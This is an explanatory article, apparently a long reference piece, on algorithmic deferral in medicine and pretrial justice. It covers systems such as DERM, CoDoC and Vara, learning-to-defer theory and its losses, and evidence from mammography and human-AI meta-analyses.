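# Algorithmic deferral in medicine and the courts: which cases go to a machine, which to a specialist or judge, and what justifies the choice

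## What a deferral system does, and how it differs from giving advice

Algorithmic deferral divides decisions between a computer program and people. The program decides some cases itself and defers the rest to a person, such as a dermatologist or a judge, in the hope that the two together will make fewer errors than either would alone. Computer scientists have studied the idea as "learning to defer" since David Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Hospitals and courts use similar arrangements, some built on neural networks and others on little more than a score and a list of criteria.

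Suppose a GP in England is worried about a patient's mole and refers her to the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. A member of staff photographs the mole with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM, a program made by the company Skin Analytics, labels it. According to NICE's *The technologies*, part of an assessment by the institute that advises the English health service on treatments and devices, if the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with her result and advice on what to watch for, and if the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist studies the images and decides what to do. A wrong discharge could mean she misses the months when a melanoma is easiest to treat. An unneeded referral to the dermatologist causes her some worry and perhaps a biopsy, and takes up time the specialist could have given to another waiting patient.

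Suppose police in Kentucky arrest a man for a minor theft. Within 24 hours a pretrial specialist, who works for the court system, checks his record and calculates a risk score, which estimates from recorded facts how likely he is to miss his court date or be arrested again. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services, a defendant who meets the criteria is released on his own promise to return, without a judge reviewing his case first. For anyone else, the specialist takes the findings to a judge, who decides. The man could lose his liberty before being convicted, and quite possibly his job too, while other people bear the risk that he disappears or offends again.

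Each procedure tests for something bad and can make two kinds of error. A false negative misses a real problem, as when DERM labels a melanoma benign, or a defendant scores as low risk, goes free and never returns to court. A false positive flags a problem that isn't there, as when a harmless mole goes to the dermatologist, or a defendant who would have returned to court scores as high risk and a judge who has that score keeps him in jail.

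According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, and in one study in ordinary NHS use DERM caught 94.0% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 73.3% of the lesions that were not cancer (its specificity). If those rates held for 1,000 urgent referrals, DERM would miss three or four of the 60 cancers and send about 250 of the 940 harmless cases on to a dermatologist. Because the study was small, the number of missed cancers could plausibly be anywhere from one to nine. A more cautious cut-off would miss fewer cancers but send more harmless cases to a dermatologist.

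The patient's discharge is an autonomous decision, meaning that it takes effect without a person reviewing the case. Her GP saw the mole and somebody photographed it, but no clinician checks the label before she is sent home. The defendant's release differs slightly because a pretrial specialist applies set criteria to his file, so a person does see the case, though no judge does.

### Four arrangements

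Human-AI collaboration is a loose phrase that covers at least four ways of putting software into a decision.

- The algorithm decides some cases and defers the rest. DERM works like this when a hospital runs it without clinical review.
- The algorithm advises a person who decides every case. Moleanalyzer pro, another skin program, gives a doctor extra information for deciding whether to take a biopsy; NICE left it out of the assessment because its purpose is not to sort referrals.
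- The algorithm sets how much human attention a case gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, a program sent each mammogram to one radiologist or to two.
- The algorithm chooses which person decides. Since January 2018 a program at the Polish Ministry of Justice has assigned court cases to judges by lottery, as Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) recounts.

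Strictly speaking, only DERM without clinical review is deferral. In the Swedish trial, even the mammograms with the lowest scores went to a radiologist, and the Polish lottery doesn't help decide who should win the case.

Real systems mix these arrangements, which is one reason people confuse them. The Swedish program also helped the radiologists detect cancers, which is advice. In Kentucky, the judge who receives a deferred case also receives the pretrial findings. DERM can run with a "second read", in which a health professional reviews its assessment, so that it no longer decides anything alone. NICE notes that second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had proposed, so adding a reader changed what happened to many patients even though the software and its labels stayed the same. The readers were not necessarily right. DERM by itself had caught between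 96% and 100% of the cancers there, so few of the overturned discharges can have been cancers.

Researchers agree on the line between deferral and advice. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe deferral as delegation, where either the person or the program alone produces the final judgment. With advice, both produce a judgment and somebody has to combine them. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) deals with a refinement of advice in which a program chooses, case by case, what information to show the human. This can look like deferral, but the human still makes every decision.

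How much work a deferral system saves experts depends on its deferral rate, the share of all cases it passes to people. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway, which would put the deferral rate near 70%. Designers often cap this rate in advance because a clinic has a limited number of specialists. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) includes such a cap in its definition of the problem.

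### Why the better machine need not get every case

Giving every case to a program may not be the best policy, even if the program makes fewer errors than doctors do. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) showed why, and later work on deferral, including that of Okati and colleagues, starts from its argument.

Their example was diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from high blood sugar that can cause blindness. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye, and the most important practical question is whether the patient needs a specialist. Raghu and colleagues compared individual doctors with a neural network on photographs whose correct grade a group of doctors had agreed on after discussion. The doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of the images and the network on roughly 4%. The best division of the images between the network and the doctors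 reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%.

Part of the gain comes from differences in difficulty between images. The network performed better on average, but on about 5% of images a doctor was less likely to err. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by how far they expected the network to outperform the doctors, the network made no errors on the top 44%. With a cruder ranking, by the network's own uncertainty, it made no errors on the 35% of images with the lowest uncertainty.

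The other part of the gain comes from freeing doctors' time. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs and enough doctors for one opinion on each. If the network grades 500, the doctors can give two opinions on each of the remaining 500. Several doctors had already graded every test image, so Raghu and colleagues could measure how much the extra opinions helped by drawing grades at random and combining them. A program that was no better than the doctors on average could still be useful, because it would free them to give second opinions on the cases where those help.

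A hospital might regard an error by a machine as much worse than the same error by a doctor. Even a very heavy penalty for machine errors would not send every case back to the doctors, because on images where the machine makes no errors, the total penalty is still zero. This argument is strong, but it depends on the error count being exactly zero. Raghu and colleagues used the correct answers to find where the error-free images ended, whereas a clinic has to fix its cut-off beforehand, and a machine that made no errors on a test set may still make errors on next year's patients. The study also relied on stored grades, so nobody observed how doctors perform when only the hard images reach them.

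Okati and colleagues later proved more generally that if the program errs more than the experts on some group of cases, then some way of dividing the cases between them works better than giving the program every case. The proof doesn't show how to find that division. In the eye study, ranking cases by the doctors' and the network's actual errors did much better than ranking them by predicted errors, so the predictions still missed a good part of the possible gain.

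Errors differ from case to case, often because the person knows something that the program does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts well whether a man will go to the cinema but does not include whether he has just broken his leg.

The usual name for the result that everyone is after is complementarity: person and algorithm together make fewer or less costly errors than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as

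$$L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\},$$

where the three losses measure the errors of the team, of the human alone and of the AI alone. They have in mind a human who consults an AI, but the inequality serves equally well for a pair that splits the cases between them. The eye study passes, since 3.5 is less than both 5.5 and 4. It is a modest test, however. Two poor decision-makers can pass it by being slightly less poor together. Nobody can compute it until the true answers are in, and a good total can hide a group of patients for whom the combination is worse. Nor does the inequality register what the improvement cost in time and effort.

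### Why not advise on every case?

In a deferral system, nobody consults the doctor on the cases that the program settles. Showing the doctor the program's estimate every time would draw on both, but people are rather bad at using such estimates. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, which is a mistake when both rest on the same shadow in the same X-ray. The paper concludes that unless someone can correct these habits, the best design gives a case either to the human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

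An online fact-checking experiment supports the same conclusion. The best policy in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount.

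Advice can still work. In a mathematical model, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a range of AI capability in which an assisted human beats both the human and the AI alone. Below that range, the human's misuse of weak advice does more harm than the advice does good, and above it the AI does better without the human. The range narrows as the human's information overlaps more with the AI's, and when the overlap is small it has no lower limit. Campagner and colleagues found a similar effect at the upper end in seven clinical case studies. When the algorithm was much stronger than the people using it, they stopped correcting it and the combination lost its advantage, which the study calls a dominance trap. They also found that a combination can keep its advantage even when people rely too much on the machine, provided that the two make different mistakes. The case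 for deferral over advice is therefore strongest where the program is good and people handle its output badly. This seems to be true of radiology, but it can't be assumed of courtrooms without evidence.

### Medicine and the courts

There are too few dermatologists and judges. The NHS in England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies, according to a 2021 report cited by NICE. NHS England's figures show that more than 650,000 people entered the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than the standard 28 days to have cancer confirmed or ruled out. AlgorithmWatch's *All Rise For the Honorable AI* quotes a critic of court automation who says some judges in Poland handle up to 600 cases a year. In both settings, delay harms people, most plainly a defendant who waits in a cell for a decision, and a wrong decision can be very hard to undo.

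The comparison fails in two places. A diagnosis can usually be checked later, by biopsy or by the course of the disease, but the checking is incomplete. The company's NHS data covered 85,955 lesions, and NICE counted only 27,747 that had both a recent version of DERM and a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. In court, if the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody will ever learn whether he would have come back for his hearing.

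A judge also does more than predict. She exercises public authority over someone whom the law presumes innocent and who, as Kentucky Pretrial Services puts it, is entitled to reasonable bail. She can accept a promise, require a third party to sign, or set a sum in cash. No later fact will show which of these was correct, whereas a biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma. Patients also have more say than defendants over whether the machine is used. NHS England recommends that clinics obtain a patient's informed consent before DERM analyses her images. In Kentucky, a defendant may decline the interview, but staff must still carry out the background check and the risk assessment.

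## How a system learns which cases to pass to a person

The simplest deferral rule uses only the machine's confidence. Most diagnostic programs attach a probability to each possible answer, so a hospital could let the program decide whenever its top answer scores above 95% and send everything else to a doctor. Computer scientists call this rejection learning, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In the standard version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejected case carries a fixed penalty *c*. The program should then answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − *c*, so a penalty of 0.05 for rejection gives the 95% cut-off.

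A fixed cost for rejecting a case doesn't suit deferral to doctors, because a doctor's advantage over the program varies from case to case. It would suit a laboratory test with a constant price and reliability. Some scans are so blurred that the doctor will do no better than the program, and sending them to her wastes her time. On others, the program is fairly confident but the doctor would still do better, perhaps because she has the patient's notes. Madras and colleagues made roughly this objection when they introduced learning to defer, which trains the deferral rule on the expert's past errors as well as the program's.

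### The rule for one expert

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the problem in a form that much later work has kept. Let $x$ be the recorded facts about a case, $y$ the true answer, $h(x)$ the program's answer and $m$ the expert's answer. The deferral rule $r(x)$ equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the program decides. The expected loss of the whole system is

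$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+c(x)\big)\;\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\Big].$$

The first term counts the program's errors on the cases it keeps. The second counts the expert's errors on the cases that reach her, plus a penalty $c(x)$ for asking her, measured in errors. If $c(x)$ is 0.05, the hospital would accept five extra errors to spare its experts a hundred cases. All errors weigh the same here, but the general version can give a missed melanoma more weight than an unneeded biopsy.

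The best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. If the program decides, it should name the likeliest answer, and its chance of error is one minus the probability of that answer. If the expert decides, the expected cost is her chance of error plus the price of asking. The system should take the cheaper option, so it should defer when

$$P(m=y\mid x)-c(x)\;>\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

The program should defer to the expert when her chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking her, exceeds its own chance of being right. Suppose the program is 70% sure of its diagnosis, the expert is right on 88% of such cases, and the penalty is 0.05. The case goes to her because 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83, which exceeds 0.70. If she were right on only 72% of such cases, the result would be 0.67, and the program should keep the case even though it is no surer than before.

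Rejection learning is the special case in which the total loss from deferring to the expert is always the same. The left-hand side is then 1 − *c*, and the rule reduces to Chow's cut-off.

The rule also works when the expert has information the program lacks, because it requires only an estimate of how often she is right on cases with the same recorded facts.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of three kinds.

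| Kind of scan | Number | Machine errs on | Clinician errs on | Machine's errors | Clinician's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 2% | 4% | 12 | 24 |
| Medium | 300 | 10% | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 12% | 30 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 72 | 66 |

The clinician is slightly better overall. If she takes the 100 hard scans and the machine keeps the rest, the two make 12 + 30 + 12 = 54 errors, fewer than either would make alone, and she reads only a tenth of the scans. Sending her the medium scans as well would leave the total at 54 and quadruple her work, so if the rule gives any weight to reducing her work, it leaves them with the machine. A cut-off on the machine's confidence could do equally well here, but only if someone set it between 70% and 90%. The 95% cut-off would send her all 400 medium and hard scans.

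All this assumes that somebody can tell which scans are hard before the answers are known. If nothing in the recorded facts distinguishes them, every scan gets the same estimated accuracy, 92.8% for the machine and 93.4% for the clinician, and the rule treats all 1,000 alike. With no penalty for asking the clinician, she reads every scan and makes 66 errors. With a penalty above 0.006 of an error per scan, the machine reads every scan and makes 72. Sending the clinician 100 scans at random would prevent 0.6 of an error on average. She is still far better than the machine on the hard scans, but the system cannot pick them out to send to her.

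A system that recognises only some of the hard scans gets only some of the benefit. If it passes the clinician 50 hard scans and 50 easy ones, the total is 64 errors. If it passes her 40 hard and 60 easy, the total is 66, the same as if she had read every scan, though she still saves nine-tenths of her time. Any confidence cut-off works worst on scans where the machine is confident but wrong, because these stay with the machine.

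### Why training is difficult

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the system must learn its rule from past cases. Training a neural network means making small adjustments to many numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. An error count is a poor guide for this because most small adjustments change none of the answers, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. The problem is also circular, because the best classifier depends on which cases it will keep, and the best deferral rule depends on which cases the classifier gets wrong.

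Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that learning a classifier and a deferral rule together can be computationally hard. Their proof uses the simplest kind of model, in which the classifier and the rule each split the cases with a straight line (or a flat plane, if there are more than two facts per case). Even if some pair of lines makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Without deferral, a perfect line is easy to find when one exists.

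Mozannar and Sontag's way round the difficulty is a surrogate loss, a smoother formula that a computer can minimise in place of the error count. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A program that chooses among $K$ diagnoses gets $K+1$ outputs, which a standard function turns into shares that add up to one. Write $p_y$ for the share of the true diagnosis and $p_\bot$ for the share of "defer". The loss on one training case is

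$$-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\bot.$$

If the expert got the case wrong, the second term disappears, and training pushes the program to learn the right diagnosis for itself, as it would in ordinary training. If the expert got it right, the program can lower the loss by raising the share of the right diagnosis or the share of "defer". Over many similar cases these pushes balance when

$$p_k=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)},\qquad p_\bot=\frac{P(m=y\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}.$$

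The shares all have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the program's best answer. This is the optimal rule if the cost of asking the expert is ignored. In the worked example, a hard scan with two possible diagnoses has shares of 37% for the more likely diagnosis, 16% for the other and 47% for "defer", so it goes to the clinician.

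Statisticians call this property consistency. It holds for a model that can represent any rule, which no real model can. Mozannar and colleagues built a small artificial problem that a pair of lines could solve perfectly, but every earlier method they tried, including this one, failed to find a good pair. They offered an exact method for datasets of moderate size and a new surrogate for larger ones.

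It is easier to train the classifier first and then fit a deferral rule to it. This "staged" learning can perform worse than training the two together, because a jointly trained classifier can sacrifice accuracy on the cases the expert will handle to improve it on the others. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) showed that the possible loss from staging becomes small when the classifier is much more flexible than the deferral rule. Leitão and colleagues point out that joint training also has drawbacks, since the classifier cannot give the expert useful advice on the cases it neglected or take them over if she is away. With a large neural network and a simple deferral rule, staging looks like the sensible default.

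### CoDoC

CoDoC, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023, is a very simple form of staged learning. It is an add-on to an existing diagnostic AI. Regulation or commercial secrecy often prevents a hospital from altering such a program, so CoDoC leaves it unchanged, as Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues explain in the article's 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*.

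For each past case used in training, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the diagnosis that a biopsy or other test later established. It never uses the images.

1. The developers fix the cut-off above which the AI on its own would call a scan positive.
2. They separate the past cases by whether the disease was present and by what the clinician said, and estimate how the AI's scores are spread within each group.
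3. From these spreads they calculate, for every possible score, whether the clinician or the AI does better on cases with that score. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much a missed disease counts against a false alarm. They call the result the advantage function.
4. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage lies with the clinician. In the example that Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, use to illustrate the method, this is a band in the middle. The AI's answer stands when the score is very low or very high.

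The second step needs care because screening data contain few cancers. CoDoC smooths the distributions of scores before comparing them, so that a handful of odd cases cannot move the boundaries much. An alternative is to try many pairs of cut-offs and keep the pair that performs best on past cases, but with little data many pairs perform equally well, and some of them will do badly on new patients. The two methods gave nearly identical results on the large datasets, but smoothing did better on a small American one that had only 26 cancers to learn from.

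Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored data from three countries. The British test set held mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and sometimes a third arbitrates. One American set came from NYU Langone Health, where a single radiologist reads each exam. In Dhaka, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis, and five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists judged from the X-ray who needed the laboratory test. The study used half of these people's data for training and half for testing. Selected results follow, with sensitivity first and specificity second, in per cent.

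| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| UK, double reading, set to find more cancers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 |
| NYU, single reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Dhaka, third manufacturer's AI | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Dhaka, fifth manufacturer's AI | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

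The first row is the best evidence for CoDoC. The system found as many cancers as double reading, with fewer false positives, and cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Google DeepMind announced a 25% reduction in false positives, but the rates in the preprint imply about 20%, since the share of healthy women recalled falls from 3.9% to 3.1%. Either reduction would be a large gain for a screening programme.

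In the second row, sensitivity rose but specificity fell by one percentage point. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as no loss of specificity because their test allowed a drop of up to five points. About 16 in every 1,000 of these women had cancer, so for every 2,000 women screened, this setting would find roughly one more cancer and recall about 20 more healthy women. Some screening programmes might accept that trade. The NYU figures are imprecise because the test set held only about 30 cancers. A sensitivity of 96.7% means that one was missed, and a second miss would have lowered it to 93%.

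The tuberculosis results show where the method stops working. All five AI systems outperformed the radiologists. Deferral still improved three of them, with a radiologist reading one in every three or four X-rays, but it did not significantly improve the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test data and allowing it to defer in up to ten separate score ranges, and still found almost no room for improvement. For those two systems, the score did not identify cases where a radiologist would do better. This is the same failure as in the worked example, but in real data, and a hospital can run the same check before it buys anything.

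No clinician used CoDoC in these studies. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". The team took old readings and calculated what would have happened without some of them. As in the eye study, nobody observed how doctors perform on cases that a program has passed to them. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues told clinicians that a model had abstained. These clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. If the same happens in screening, some of the errors eliminated in the simulation will still occur in the clinic.

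### The missing expert answers

CoDoC could use British mammograms because people had read every one of them. The main criticism of learning to defer is that most workplaces have no such records. Leitão and colleagues, some of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, give the example of online payments, where a program processes thousands of purchases a day and human analysts review perhaps the most difficult 5%. To train a deferral rule in the usual way, the company would need the analysts' verdict on every purchase in the training set, including those the program would normally handle alone. Courts lack these records too. When a pretrial specialist in Kentucky releases a defendant, there is no record of what a judge would have decided.

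Mozannar and Sontag suggested filling the gaps with a model of the expert, trained on the cases she did see. Leitão and colleagues reply that this fails when those cases are not a random sample, and they almost never are. Analysts see the purchases on which the program is unsure, so their record on these is weak evidence of how they would do on routine ones. A successful system also stops the collection of data needed to retrain it. If a British screening centre adopted CoDoC, radiologists would stop reading the mammograms with very low and very high scores, so the centre could not retrain the rule in the same way when its scanners or staff changed. The true answers may also be missing, as they are for defendants who stay in jail.

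Staged learning partly answers the criticism. The classifier can learn from all the cases with a known outcome, and only the deferral rule needs the expert's answers. Charusaie and colleagues proved that this can make better use of a small number of expert answers than training the classifier and the deferral rule together. But their proof assumes that cases with and without an expert's answer come from the same population, and Leitão and colleagues say they don't.

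A second proposal from Charusaie and colleagues is active learning. The system chooses which cases to show the expert, looking for the boundary between those she gets right and those she gets wrong, and so learns her strengths from far fewer answers. This deals with the biased sample, because the analysts no longer see only what the old system sent them. It also means paying experts to judge cases that don't otherwise need their judgment, and it is unclear how many such cases the system requires. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that a few hundred examples are typically enough for CoDoC, but the British version used 60,755 cases, most of them to choose among candidate rules. A few hundred extra readings seem affordable for a hospital. A court would have to ask judges for hypothetical rulings on people already released, and judges may not take these as seriously as real ones.

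Researchers have mostly dealt with the shortage of data from real experts by simulating it, taking the true answers and making some of them wrong at a chosen rate. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, say that this is standard practice and present their own study as the first on real medical readings. CoDoC had already used real readings, so that claim can hold only if one excludes rules that learn from the AI's score alone and not from the case itself. Their main dataset has 324 chest X-rays, each read by up to ten radiologists, with and without AI assistance. The AI was right on 92.0% of the findings, the unaided radiologists on 91.9% and the assisted radiologists on 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

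Sun and colleagues then added a third option, deferring to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. This is hard to reconcile with the radiology experiment in which the best designs rarely gave doctors AI assistance, but the evidence is limited. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers merged them into one composite reader, which does not represent any actual radiologist. The rule also did equally well when its only input was the name of the disease. In that form it could not identify difficult patients and could only learn which of the three options to use for each disease. Its main advantage may be that a hospital could write it on a sheet of paper.

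### Experiments that combine people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested how well people and AI perform together and alone. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

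The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design and an AI with 73% accuracy on each task. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

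These figures mostly measure the effect of AI advice, although they are often read as a verdict on human-AI collaboration in general. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance by giving the person and the AI separate parts of a task. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm. The meta-analysis is good evidence against assuming that advice helps, but it provides almost no evidence on whether deferral would do better.

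The main finding has held up in later work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines whether the design of the same studies partly explains this finding, since people can hardly learn when to trust a machine unless they find out whether they were right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a new meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* in October, limited to generative AI, which produces text or images. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

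This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures. The finding is only weak evidence for deferral. Dividing a task into parts is different from dividing cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked 30 papers at each stage.

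### Language models as the machine

Language models often perform better than the people they assist. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and written cases leave out most of a doctor's work, but the gap suggests that the physicians made little use of the good advice they had. The experiment does not show which cases a hospital should have kept for physicians.

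A larger model can stand in for the expert and supply the missing answers. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) trained a small language model to recognise sentences that report a harmful drug reaction, and let it pass difficult sentences to a larger model, GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano can answer every training case without anyone having to hire an expert for extra readings. The small model had an F1 score of 0.911 and the large one 0.765, where F1 combines the share of reactions found with the share of alarms that were correct. Together they reached 0.928, with 7% of sentences passed on. As in the eye study, consulting the weaker of the two helped on some cases. But a simple confidence cut-off had already reached 0.921, and on 500 test sentences a difference of 0.007 may be chance.

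No person decides anything in that system, so it is deferral only by analogy. Its deferral model learns to predict only when the small program errs, not when the large one does, which makes it closer to rejection learning despite its name. Kondadadi and Ortega report a larger gain on a second task, classifying treatment outcomes in hospital notes. But two other language models supplied the answers treated as correct, and the researchers dropped every case on which those two disagreed. That probably removed many of the cases that would have best tested deferral.

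Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested when three language models, versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT, would give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. They took 50 synthetic patients and revealed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of each patient's record, which made 200 situations. The models were given identical records, but in 137 of the 200 situations they did not all choose the same action. Even with the full record, Qwen asked for more information in half the cases. The settings were not quite equal, since Yang and Wu ran GPT with its reasoning switched off, but a hospital that changed supplier could end up with a very different deferral rate.

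They also tested Qwen with a simpler choice between diagnosing and abstaining. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. Adding the third option turned 14 of the wrong diagnoses into correct ones or deferrals, but Qwen no longer reached a correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 situations it had previously got right. New errors elsewhere offset the 14 corrections, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed.

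Neither Yang and Wu nor the models had a record of which cases a clinician would have got right, so Yang and Wu could not say whether any single deferral was correct. The models' instructions described deferral as handing the case to a clinician but gave no information about how good that clinician was or what her time cost, so the models had no data for comparing her chance of being right with their own.

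## Breast screening: which mammograms are read by two people, one or none

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy (*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). Nearly all of this work involves healthy breasts. In a large German study, radiologists recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women, and only six of the 42 had cancer.

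Even with two readers, doctors diagnose breast cancer in some women after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow quickly after the scan, some do not show up on a mammogram, and some were visible but missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

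A comparison of two ways of screening should count interval cancers as well as the cancers found at screening. A method can find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have made the woman ill, and she then goes through treatment for nothing. Doctors worry about this most with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Interval cancers have usually grown enough to cause symptoms, so a fall in their number is better evidence that screening is doing good. Counting them takes two or three years.

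### Germany: two readers for every scan

A program has the least power over the result when it can only trigger another review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which people read each mammogram as usual and the AI then checked the scans they had cleared. If the AI flagged a scan, two or three senior readers reviewed it and decided the result. The AI could therefore add to the radiologists' work but not replace any of the usual human readers.

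*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women who attended screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites used a decision-referral program from the Berlin company Vara. The program tags the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. A "safety net" covers the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads the scan without help, and if she calls it clear, an alert marks the suspicious area and asks her to reconsider. The remaining scans get neither a tag nor an alert.

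PRAIM tested a program that advised radiologists and, despite the name of the design, decided no cases itself. Radiologists also read the scans tagged normal, though faster, taking a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for scans with neither a tag nor an alert.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the program. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the group without AI, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalled about the same share of women in both. In 204 women with cancer, a radiologist had called the scan clear but revised that reading after the alert. In situ cancers made up more than half of the difference between the groups, at 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. Invasive cancers were found in 5.2 per 1,000 women with AI and 4.8 without, a difference that could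 be due to chance.

These rates are statistical estimates, and they differ from the raw counts, which were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each scan, and the worklist already showed them which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some read all the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had a zoom function that Vara's lacked at first, and consensus meetings run more smoothly when everyone has used the same viewer. As a result, the AI group included a disproportionate number of healthy women, which made the AI look less useful than it was.

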